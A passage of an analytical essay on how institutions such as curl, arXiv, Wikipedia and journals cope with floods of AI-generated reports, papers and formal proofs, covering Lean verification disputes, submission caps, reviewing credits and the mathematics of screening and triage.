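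In 2019, curl began paying rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg told The Stack that the programme cost over $100,000 and led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The money also attracted people hoping to get lucky. In October 2024, Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* showed that 65.3% of reports did not identify even an ordinary bug. By Stenberg's account, more than 15% of reports in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% from the start of 2025. He blamed both obviously AI-written reports and reports by people who did not realise AI had misled them.

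Stenberg tried several remedies for AI-generated bug reports to curl, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. The submission form asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. In January 2026, after seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, Stenberg decided to remove the financial incentive, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) set 31 January as the last day for rewards.

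AI had also been useful by then. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In March, useful reports became the norm. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that worthless AI reports are no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities has returned to 15% or 16%. Better AI tools are a likely reason why the remaining reports became so detailed and why their number doubled. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money, but that would not explain either change.

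This success has increased the work. If reports arrive at twice the 2025 rate and the confirmed share has risen from under 5% to about 15.5%, the team is receiving more than six times as many real vulnerabilities. It is also receiving about 75% more reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities, though many of these now describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. In one week in April, for example, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. By May, more than one report was arriving each day, and Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had become concerned about his hours (quoted in Willison, 2026).

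The confirmed flaws then need repairs. According to Stenberg's weekly message of 12 June, eighteen were waiting for the next release. An outside engineer, probably using OpenAI's models, had just spent a week on the code and added 22 issues, of which the team had so far confirmed one as a vulnerability. The release planned for 14 October will fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant. Stenberg's announcement does not separate those that people found with AI from the rest, so the total does not measure AI's contribution.

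### Who pays for the checking

The three projects differ most in what happens when nobody has time to check.

| | Wikipedia | Community Notes | curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Editors, or whoever wants removed text back | Volunteer raters | A small team of maintainers |
| What happens without a check | Text stays up unless editors have reason to distrust its author | The post stays up without a note | The report waits, and a real flaw may stay open |
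| Speed of correction | Immediate deletion once an administrator sees clear signs, otherwise about a week | About 15 hours on average, and the post itself stays | A false report costs time until the team rejects it |
| What a bad contributor loses | Her earlier edits and the benefit of the doubt | An AI note writer loses part of its daily quota | Very little, since she can open a new account |

Wikipedia can leave the work of checking to contributors because it can do without any particular paragraph. The curl team cannot, because if it ignored everyone with a poor record, it might miss the one report that mattered. X can leave a note unrated without adding to its volunteers' work, but readers then have to judge the post without the note.

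Contributors' reputations also work differently. The quota for AI note writers resembles penalties based on an author's error rate, and it suits machines because the operator can write fewer notes as soon as their quality drops. The quota applies only to those who write corrections, while people who write misleading posts face a public note. Miller and colleagues cite research in which such notes roughly doubled the odds that people deleted their posts. Wikipedia's presumptive removal penalizes editors for a long record of careless editing, but someone with a new account has no record to penalize.

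AI helps most with the early steps of public scrutiny, by finding a possible error, searching for sources and drafting a correction. People must then decide whether to accept the results, so their workload grows unless the software also reduces what they must examine. X is testing one way to share the work. After users flag a post, a model drafts a note, and people then rate the draft and help improve it. Reusing old corrections would save more work. *Community Notes Across Platforms* searched Bluesky, another social network, for claims that notes on X had already addressed. Some of the matching posts appeared after the note was approved on X, so software could have offered the correction there immediately, without waiting for volunteers to rate a new one.

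## Making claims easier to check

Before a Wikipedia editor or a curl maintainer can judge a claim, she has to work out what it is based on. The producer could do that work once and share the result. Otherwise, as Ma points out, every reader has to repeat it. If an author spends ten hours laying out her evidence and this saves each reader two hours, it takes five readers to make up the time. For an answer that only one person reads, laying out the evidence is worthwhile only if a machine can do most of the work.

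A producer can supply links from each claim to its evidence, a structured record of the argument, code that repeats the analysis, or a formal proof. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Links to evidence

A link from a claim to its source shows where the claim came from, but not whether it is true. If a chatbot says that a drug is safe in pregnancy and links to a passage, a reader can confirm within a minute or two that the passage says so. But the passage may describe a badly run study, or later research may have contradicted it.

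Most chatbots link to a whole page or paper, so the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links individual claims. A language model first lists the claims in a set of research papers, paragraph by paragraph. When a user asks a question, the system splits the chatbot's answer into claims and matches them with those from the papers. It then shows which claims in the answer have no support in the papers, and which claims in the papers the answer left out. The matching is automatic, so a link can be wrong.

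Twenty-six researchers each edited machine-written text in two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less when they used PaperTrail, but they did not rewrite its text any more heavily. The study measured rewriting by the number of characters changed, which is crude because correcting a wrong figure may take only one keystroke. Participants also found the display cluttered and were short of time. Even so, the result is discouraging for high volumes of claims, where readers are always short of time and may skip a check even if a link makes it quicker.

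### Structured records

A paper presents its argument in reading order, so a reviewer has to reconstruct which evidence supports which claim. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a network of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions joined by relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". For example, a paper on tutoring might claim that tutored pupils scored 8% higher. The blueprint would connect this claim to the test results and to the assumption that the pupils who dropped out resembled those who stayed. A reader who doubts the assumption can see at once which conclusions depend on it, and several reviewers can divide the network among themselves.

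A blueprint lets readers verify that every claim has some stated support, but not that the support is good, because each "supports" relation is itself a claim by the author. Ma says that outside mathematics the aim is easier inspection, not certification. The proposal also concerns only validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims. A better record of one paper cannot show its novelty or significance, which depend on what the field already knows and cares about.

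The audit of the AI research system XCIENTIST gives the idea some support. It left far fewer of that system's well-documented claims unsettled than of other systems' claims, though the systems may have differed in other ways. A careless author could have a model fill in a tidy blueprint for a worthless paper, so a blueprint is no better than polished prose as a sign of effort. But an auditor can find the carelessness more easily in a blueprint, by picking ten "supports" relations at random and looking at each.

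### Code that others can run

If an author publishes her data and program, anyone can run the program and compare its output with the paper. This checks whether the data and program produce the reported numbers. A computer can do this without a person, so it stays inexpensive at any volume.

Ma's list of faults that AI has brought into papers includes results that the stated procedure never produced and code that does not match the method in the text. Rerunning the code catches invented results but can miss a mismatch between code and text. If the tutoring study's code silently drops pupils with low scores, every rerun will report the same 8%, and somebody has to read the code to notice. A rerun also cannot show that the pupils existed.

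### What a formal proof verifies

A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in a programming language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Writing a formal proof used to take people months or years, but models can now do much of it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, an OpenAI model spent about 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long as finding it.

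In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, the consultant Maher Kallel and the business-school academic Mohamed El Louadi separate three questions that people treat as one when they call a proof "verified": whether the proof follows, whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, and whether the result matters. A proof assistant's kernel checks only whether the proof follows. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification of the Navier-Stokes proof "all but guarantees its correctness". This is true of the formal statement, but it assumes that someone translated the original question correctly.

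Translation can go wrong in small ways. If someone defines a prime as a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, then 1 counts as a prime, and the kernel will accept proofs of statements about "primes" that are false of real primes. The order of words such as "every" and "some" also matters. Even if every lock has a key, there may be no single key that opens every lock. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Flyspeck, a careful project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. The density bound contained an error term with a constant *c*. The intended claim needed the same constant for all packings, but the version that a later reader examined allowed a different constant for each packing.

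Such mistakes are not rare. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, all in problems that had passed the machine check. Some concerned empty theorems, which are true only because nothing meets their conditions, like a theorem about even primes above 2.

### One result in May, ten in August

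In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points, among *n* points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum grew barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs is at least *n* to the power 1 + ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. The proof uses number systems in which each number corresponds to a point in many planes at once. Some of these numbers lie exactly one unit from the origin in every plane, so adding one of them to any other number moves that number's point by one unit in every plane. The proof shows that some systems have so many of these numbers that a well-chosen set of points has more unit distances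 than Erdős thought possible. Alon and colleagues replaced one step with a simpler one, traced the main ideas to earlier work, and calculated that ε could be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough because any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture.

The title page of the paper digesting the proof names nine mathematicians, not five as Kallel and El Louadi say. They also say the mathematicians digested the proof within a day, but that refers to when the paper was published, not how long the work took. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the paper came out alongside the announcement. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI had privately contacted several of the mathematicians beforehand to verify the proof.

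OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on 1 August. It estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which some readers took as the total and others as the cost of each. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. The proofs had no gaps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the files were set up so that a second kernel could check them. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

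Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements, which OpenAI had put into separate files, at 55.6 KB. A person who trusts the kernel therefore has to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the material. But the statements contain 218 definitions written specially for them, although Lean has a large shared library of definitions that many mathematicians have examined. The statement about one lattice problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own version of a basic class of computing problems. A reader has to compare each definition with its usual meaning. The project's records list its review status as "agent-reviewed", so there is no sign that a human expert did this.

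The two releases differ in more than formal proof. In May, OpenAI found expert readers before publishing and had only one result for them to read. The unit-distance question is also simple enough that almost anyone can tell whether a statement expresses it. The contrast is good evidence that expert readers matter, but weak evidence that formal proof makes disputes harder to settle.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

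One of the August results concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if the groups satisfy two technical conditions called ICC and property (T). To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find two different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra.

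A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared the next day. According to 梦晨, Nielsen traced the argument through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups satisfied neither condition. He conceded that he had not independently checked whether another group satisfied ICC. He also wrote his objections in Lean, so both sides had machine-checked proofs. Kallel and El Louadi report that an OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory, and that others questioned where it had come from and whether a machine had written it. Some people asked language models who was right. The critique's abstract ends with "The conjecture remains open," and theHigherGeometer (2026) was still passing it on on 13 September.

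The evidence now favours OpenAI's conclusion. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a different pair of groups that also refutes the conjecture. He developed the argument with one of OpenAI's public models at about the same time, then revised and checked it himself, and he thanks several mathematicians for comments. He also explains how OpenAI's construction works and treats it as valid. If his own proof is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof fails. MathWorld's entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* (Weisstein), already lists the conjecture as disproved, but it cites only OpenAI's document, so it is not independent confirmation. No specialist appears to have published an audit of OpenAI's formal statement.

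Part of the dispute should have been easier to settle than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. They say an auditor cannot resolve the ICC objection by reading the formal statement, because the objection concerns how the proof applies its lemmas to the groups. But a counterexample is a claim that certain groups exist, and by their own account the formal statement requires those groups to be ICC and defines ICC in the standard way. If the kernel works, such groups exist, however the proof reached them. The groups in the code could still differ from those in the manuscript, in which case the manuscript would need correcting, but the conjecture would still be false.

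The kernel cannot check whether the other local definitions in the 223-line statement, such as those of property (T) and of the algebra, are correct. The definition of property (T), for example, covers only some of the spaces that the usual one does. This is probably harmless for the groups in question, but only someone who knows the field can tell.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant. The August release had not included the number of problems attempted, an omission that both Willison (2026) and Kallel and El Louadi noticed. An independent group of mathematicians advised on the release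 but did not endorse the findings.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, while Infobae says that outside experts had found the error behind the withdrawals.

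The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because nobody picked manuscripts to check at random or read them all in a day. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts could get a better estimate by reading a random sample. If they read 60 of the manuscripts without Lean proofs and found no serious errors, they could estimate that fewer than about 5% of such manuscripts contain one.

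Outside checking has started slowly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it.

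A rough calculation shows how much time formal proof could save. Suppose that 156 of the 372 families (42%) have Lean proofs, and that an expert needs 16 hours to check a formal statement but 80 to check an ordinary proof. The formalised families would take about 2,500 hours and the other 216 about 17,300, for a total of about ten years of full-time work for one person. Formalising everything would cut this to three years. The hours per result are guesses, but a few specialists could keep up with monthly releases of this size only if formal proofs took far less time to audit than this.

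### Can a machine check that the statement fits?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no formal check can establish that a formal statement means the same as the original question. A machine can formally compare the two only if both are in formal language, so someone must first translate the question. But then it is unclear whether the translation means the same as the question, and a further translation would raise the same doubt. This process ends only when someone judges, without a formal proof, that the words and the symbols mean the same thing. They take the idea from James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that no proof about a program could guarantee how a physical computer would behave.

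The argument is sound, but it does not cover how long the final judgement takes or how often it is wrong. Shared definitions can make that judgement much quicker. If a statement uses only definitions from Lean's library, a reader can rely on the many people who have already examined them and needs to check only how the theorem combines them. Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend using shared definitions. This would not have prevented the mistake with the constant in Flyspeck, though, and someone still has to write and vet any definitions the library lacks.

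Authors can also supply test theorems about their own definitions. The faulty definition of a prime fails as soon as someone tries to prove that 1 is not prime. The Connes statement could come with proofs that its version of property (T) holds for some groups known to have the property and fails for the integers under addition, which lack it. The kernel checks these proofs, and the expert reads a few familiar statements. Such tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. A proof that the local definition is equivalent to a trusted one is better, because the reader then doesn't have to compare the two definitions.

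Two teams could also translate the question into Lean separately. Lean can then check whether their statements are equivalent, and a misreading will survive only if both teams made it. The unit-distance proof has two independent formalisations, one of 14,831 lines and one of about 33,000. But *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that both assume the same two earlier results without proving them, so a mistake in either assumption could affect both formalisations. *Beyond the Library* compared the two assumptions with the published sources by hand. If language models write both versions, agreement is less reassuring because their errors are correlated.

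Perhaps AI can help the expert read, by explaining each definition in ordinary language or pointing out where it departs from the textbook. Kallel and El Louadi say the chain must end in unaided human judgement, but their argument shows only that it ends in a judgement no formal proof supports. A model can make such a judgement too, and people can measure how often it is wrong. For now, a model's overall verdict is weak evidence. When the mathematician in Information Age asked ChatGPT about the October release, it called one prominent result "a serious hallucination". She does not say whether ChatGPT was right, and an expert would have to do the audit to find out.

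These replies weaken the economic part of Kallel and El Louadi's argument, which assumes that nothing will greatly reduce the time an expert needs. Yet they estimate that the right reader could get through the Connes statement in an afternoon but would need days to certify its definitions, and library definitions and test theorems would shorten that work. Kallel and El Louadi are more persuasive about what formal proof takes away. A referee who works through a proof line by line also notices when the theorem's statement is odd. Once the kernel checks the proof, nobody reads it, so someone must be assigned to read the statement.

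They measured one collection from one company, used file size as a rough guide to reading effort, and took no position on whether any of the mathematics is right. They also claim that within four weeks no qualified specialist had publicly said what the Connes statement meant. Experts were certainly reading the nearly 250-page August manuscript, but that is not the same as auditing the Lean statement. Scientific American reports that many who went through the manuscript in detail grew frustrated with its academic rigour.

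Their most practical suggestion is to replace the word "verified" with four levels. At the first level, only the kernel has checked the proof. At the second, where they place the August release, the authors have also separated the statements so that others can audit them. At the third, a named expert has also read the statement. At the fourth, someone has also argued in print that the statement expresses the original question. Readers would then know which of the three questions someone had answered, except whether the result matters, which the levels don't cover.

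Only people who know the field can answer that last question. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers called the August results "extraordinarily impressive", according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Buzzard found that only seven of 30 manuscripts in his area were relevant, a reminder that a correct theorem may interest almost nobody.

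### Which claims can come with their own check

Some mathematical claims are easy to check without Lean. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of function can always be reversed. The counterexample fits in one social media post. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the function meets the conjecture's condition but sends several inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed. Anyone with algebra software can confirm both facts, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians soon did. The groups in the Connes case, by contrast, are infinite, so no such calculation can settle whether they have the right properties.

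The producer of an empirical claim, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure by five points, can supply the readings, the program that averaged them and a record of who was measured and when. A checker can then find arithmetic errors, missing patients and conclusions that go beyond the data. But the files don't show whether the blood pressure cuffs were accurate or the patients were real. Checking that requires visiting the clinic or repeating the trial, and neither becomes much cheaper when a machine writes the paper.

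Historical claims rest on documents. Readers can use a linked scan of a treaty to check the signing date it states. In history, provenance is also evidence of truth, because a record of who has held a document makes forgery less likely. It is harder to check a claim that the treaty caused a later war. An author can list the letters and dispatches that support her account, but a historian has to judge whether they are enough and whether she left out others that contradict it.

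Readers can check only part of an evaluative claim, such as that one hospital is better than another. If the producer publishes the survival rates, the waiting times and the weight it gave to each, readers can confirm that the ranking follows and see whether it changes under their own weights. But no evidence from the producer can settle how many weeks of waiting a slightly better chance of survival is worth.

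## Limiting submissions and choosing what to check

Even a claim with all its evidence attached takes time to check. When more claims arrive than people can examine, an institution can accept fewer of them or choose more carefully which ones to examine. arXiv has tried the first approach on a large scale.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

Volunteer moderators look at every paper before arXiv posts it. They judge whether it is of scholarly interest and meets basic standards, not whether its results are correct. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in about eight years, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

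Growth in submissions may be uneven. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that submissions to arXiv's AI section rose more than sixfold in two years. But paulgp, writing on Substack about economics papers, found that the number of machine-learning papers grew 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile, though authors may now be filing papers under AI that they would once have filed in neighbouring sections. Even steady growth of 18% a year can overwhelm volunteers, because it nearly doubles the number of papers in four years.

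arXiv tightened its rules in steps. In late 2025, its computer science section stopped taking survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. A survey summarises existing research and a position paper argues for a view, so a language model can write either without any new results. According to a summary by dw64, authors must now document that a journal or conference accepted the paper after review, and arXiv will probably reject it if they don't. Moderators can then look at an acceptance letter instead of judging the paper. The judging moves to journals and conferences, which have too many manuscripts already, and an honest survey may reach readers months later. Authors can get around the rule by finding a lenient journal, or by adding a small experiment and calling the survey a research paper.

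In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, as Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, arXiv introduced the one-year ban for unchecked machine-written text. On 1 October, it limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month in every field.

Moderators could already restrict people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write. AI has made it hard to say how many that is, and Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out a reasonable rate and improves its moderation tools. Dietterich, who also chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

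The Insider sets out the counting rules, which mostly follow from the aim of saving moderators' time. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators had to look at them. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. Papers that the submitter deletes before publication don't count, and a paper still waiting from last month doesn't reduce this month's allowance. Since 2024, nobody has been allowed more than three papers in the queue at once.

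If Dietterich is right about who causes the trouble, the cap affects few people. If 20,000 people submitted one paper a month and 200 people submitted ten each, the cap would remove 1,600 of the 22,000 papers, or 7%, while restricting only 1% of the submitters. But the cap doesn't limit the number of submitters, so about 20,200 people sending two papers each could have submitted everything that arXiv received in September.

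telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors upload their papers. A group of twenty could then submit forty papers a month. Paper mills can have each customer upload the paper he bought. The cap is harder on a supervisor who uploads her students' work, or on a prolific researcher who works alone. It also ignores quality, so her good third paper has to wait while someone else's two worthless ones go to the moderators.

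Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of its author cap. That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap did not visibly reduce the total, although the total might have been higher without it. One month is a short trial, and total submissions are a poor measure of a rule aimed at a few heavy submitters. Changes in rejections, support tickets and waiting times would better show whether the moderators' work has become easier.

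### Fees, reviewing duties and credits

In the coverage formula, a cap reduces N, the number of claims, and so does a submission fee. In 2026, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 a paper but exempted papers whose authors had submitted nothing else. An author who expects to gain V from acceptance, and thinks she has a probability *a* of getting it, will pay a fee F only if

*a*V > F

A $100 fee makes it pointless for an author to submit a paper with less than a 5% chance of acceptance if acceptance is worth $2,000 to her, but that threshold falls to 1% if acceptance is worth $10,000. The fee deters weak papers, but less so from authors under strong career pressure, and paper mills can add it to their price. An exemption like IJCAI's also gives authors a reason to leave a shared colleague off one of their papers. Fees are hardest on researchers without grants. Waivers help them, but staff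 then have to decide who qualifies.

A duty to review instead raises H, the hours available for checking, in step with submissions. ICML, for example, requires most papers to have an author who reviews for the conference. The duty guarantees the number of reviews but not the care that goes into them. An unwilling reviewer can hand the job to a language model, as hundreds of ICML's reviewers did despite agreeing not to. ICML could reject the offenders' own papers, a penalty it can't impose on volunteers who have submitted nothing. Conscientious reviewers bear most of the burden, because a careless review also satisfies the duty unless somebody checks it.

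Credits try to do both. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, propose that researchers earn credits by writing good reviews and spend them to submit papers. The price of a submission would change every month:

new price = old price + γ × (submissions − review capacity)

Here γ is a small number that sets how fast the price changes, and the price stays between a fixed floor and ceiling. Suppose a submission costs 3 credits, γ is 0.001, and 1,500 papers arrive when reviewers can handle 1,000. The price rises to 3.5 credits, so authors have to review more or submit less. A researcher can also review in a quiet month and save the credits for a deadline.

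Newcomers would start with some credits, and people returning from a career break could get a waiver. Farooq and Iqbal expect some researchers to hoard credits, open fake accounts or praise each other's reviews. They propose expiry dates, identity checks and a search for suspicious groups. Language models are the more serious problem. The proposed quality score combines authors' ratings, consistency with senior reviewers and how specific a review is, and a model can write a specific-sounding review in minutes. An author could then use machine-written reviews to earn the credits needed to submit machine-written papers.

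To prevent this, an AI verifier would compare each review with the paper, and people would recheck a random 10% of its judgements. In *Peerify*'s tests, though, models did little better than chance at predicting which of a reviewer's claims would hold up. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their scheme works, and they planned a randomised pilot at a software engineering workshop. The closest existing scheme is weaker, because the publisher MDPI gives reviewers vouchers towards its publication fees but does not require anyone to review in order to submit.

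### Cheap screening before costly verification

None of these measures separates good papers from bad ones very well. Checkers can do that only if they have a quick way to estimate which papers need attention. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) analyses how much such an estimate can help. In its model, checkers screen K records quickly, for example by reading abstracts or running software, and then verify at most B of them thoroughly. A share p of the records is worth verifying. Screening gives each record a score, which is an unreliable guide to whether the record is worth verifying. J measures how much information the score gives about this, in bits, and is 0 if the score is useless.

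You proves that the expected number of worthwhile records among those verified cannot exceed

Bp + 0.59 × √(JKB)

Multiplying this by the information gained from each worthwhile record gives the most the checkers can learn. The first term is what they would find by choosing records at random. The second is the most screening can add, and it grows with the quality of the screen, the number of records screened and the number verified.

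For an editor looking for errors, the claims worth verifying are the false ones. Suppose she has 10,000 claims, 1% of them are false, and she can verify 100. If she chose at random, she would expect to find one false claim. With a weak screen (J = 0.001 bits, about an eightieth of what a perfect screen would provide), she could expect to find at most about 20. Doubling her checks to 200 raises this limit to 28, and doubling J instead raises it to 27. The two improvements therefore help nearly equally when errors are rare, and she should choose the one that takes less effort. A hundred more checks take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, while a better screen may need only a better prompt. If 20% of the claims were false, doubling the checks would raise the limit from 39 to 66, while doubling J would raise it only to 46. She should then verify more claims unless that takes much more effort than improving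 the screen.

These limits can be far above what a real screen achieves. The AI checker in an earlier example caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones, which makes J about 0.027 bits when 1% of claims are false. With that J, the formula allows an editor to find up to 97 false claims in 100 checks. If she picks 100 of the checker's flags at random, she finds 14, because a yes-or-no flag doesn't show which flagged claims are most doubtful.

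The benefit of screening more claims depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, even the highest are not far above the rest. In the example with the weak screen, the 100 highest-scoring claims would then include only two or three false ones, and screening 100,000 claims instead of 10,000 would add less than one more. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few claims score far above all the others, the same increase could double the benefit of screening. Looking up references gives heavy-tailed scores, because nearly all references match and one that appears in no database is very suspicious. Scores based on writing style are probably not heavy-tailed. You suggests testing this by doubling the number of claims screened and seeing whether the best few candidates improve noticeably.

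The model assumes that records are independent and take equal effort to verify, and that nobody tries to fool the screen. You acknowledges that producers may copy the features that a screen associates with truth. The model measures information gained rather than harm prevented, but an editor who can check only 100 records may care more about catching one lethal dose than twenty wrong dates.

### Triage by stakes and probability of error

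Triage rules decide which claims get scarce expert checking, and they can take harm into account. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes combining prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide what to verify. It justifies this partly with a finding that AI detects only 21% of errors in manuscripts. That figure now looks low, since the best systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test found over 70% of planted errors, though they still missed many.

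In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an expert later finds a claim false. If a contract sells for 30 cents, traders put the chance of error at roughly 30%. This works best for prominent claims, because an obscure one may attract few traders, and its author could keep the price low for a few dollars. An expert also has to check some claims to settle the contracts.

A statistical threshold flags a claim for checking when a number crosses a set value, for example when a result barely reaches significance. Anomaly detection flags claims unlike most others, such as a reported effect five times as large as any in earlier studies. Both need only software, but neither will catch an error in a result that looks ordinary.

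Suppose an editor has 10,000 machine-written claims, can check 100 of them, and has a good estimate of how often each kind of claim is false. She also assigns each kind a number for the harm done by one false claim.

| Kind of claim | Number | Harm if false | Chance of being false | Harm × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 100 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Legal deadlines | 900 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Background facts | 9,000 | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |

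The results depend on how she spends the checks, assuming that each one is accurate:

| How she spends 100 checks | False claims found | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.75 | 15.8 |
| On the claims most likely to be false | 10 | 100 |
| On the highest harm × chance | 5 | 500 |

Ranking claims by harm times the chance of error assigns every check to drug doses and prevents about 32 times as much harm as checking at random. It finds only half as many errors as checking the deadlines would, so an editor who judged ranking rules by the number of errors found would choose the wrong one. If checks take different amounts of time, she should divide harm times chance by the time each check takes. If a dose takes an hour to check and a deadline takes ten minutes, the deadlines come first, because checking them prevents 0.1 units of harm per minute, compared with 0.08 for doses.

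### Why some checks must stay random

In this example, the editor never checks a background fact or a deadline. If the model begins to misread a database and the error rate for background facts jumps from 2% to 30%, 2,700 of them will be false, and together they will do more harm than all the false doses and deadlines. Her estimate of that rate will stay at 2%, because she makes no new checks that could correct it.

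She can prevent this by using ten of her 100 checks on claims picked at random from the full set. After the fault, there is an 80% chance that those ten will include at least two false background facts, compared with about 1% before it. If they do, she would know that something had changed and could repair the cause, which would help far more than checking the facts one by one. Using ten checks this way reduces the benefit of triage by about a tenth, since she prevents about 450 units of harm instead of 500.

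Producers also learn what triggers a check. If the screen flags claims that mention milligrams, a writer can avoid it by writing "two tablets". Even without knowing the rule, he can have a model produce many versions and keep the ones that get through. Under pure triage, those versions are never checked. With ten random checks among 10,000 claims, every claim has at least a 0.1% chance of being checked. If he makes 1,000 claims and 5% are false, there is about a 5% chance that the random checks catch at least one false claim. That is a weak deterrent, but even making all 100 checks random would raise the chance only to 39%. Keeping the rule secret helps for a while, but then honest authors can't find out why their work keeps getting extra scrutiny.

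Triage can also appear to confirm a bad rule. Suppose newcomers and established authors both get 5% of their claims wrong, but 90 checks go to newcomers and ten to established authors. On average, the editor will find 4.5 errors by newcomers and 0.5 by established authors. If she compares these totals, newcomers will look nine times worse, and she will check them even more. Dividing by the number of checks fixes this mistake, but it doesn't help when the screen picked claims because they looked suspicious. Those claims will be wrong more often than the same authors' other work, and only a random sample shows how often the other work is wrong.

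Prediction markets have a similar weakness. If experts check only claims that traders consider doubtful, a trader who correctly backs a claim at a low price may never get paid. Organisers could refund bets on unchecked claims and promise to check some claims at random, so that people have a reason to trade in all claims.

### Publishing how far checking has gone

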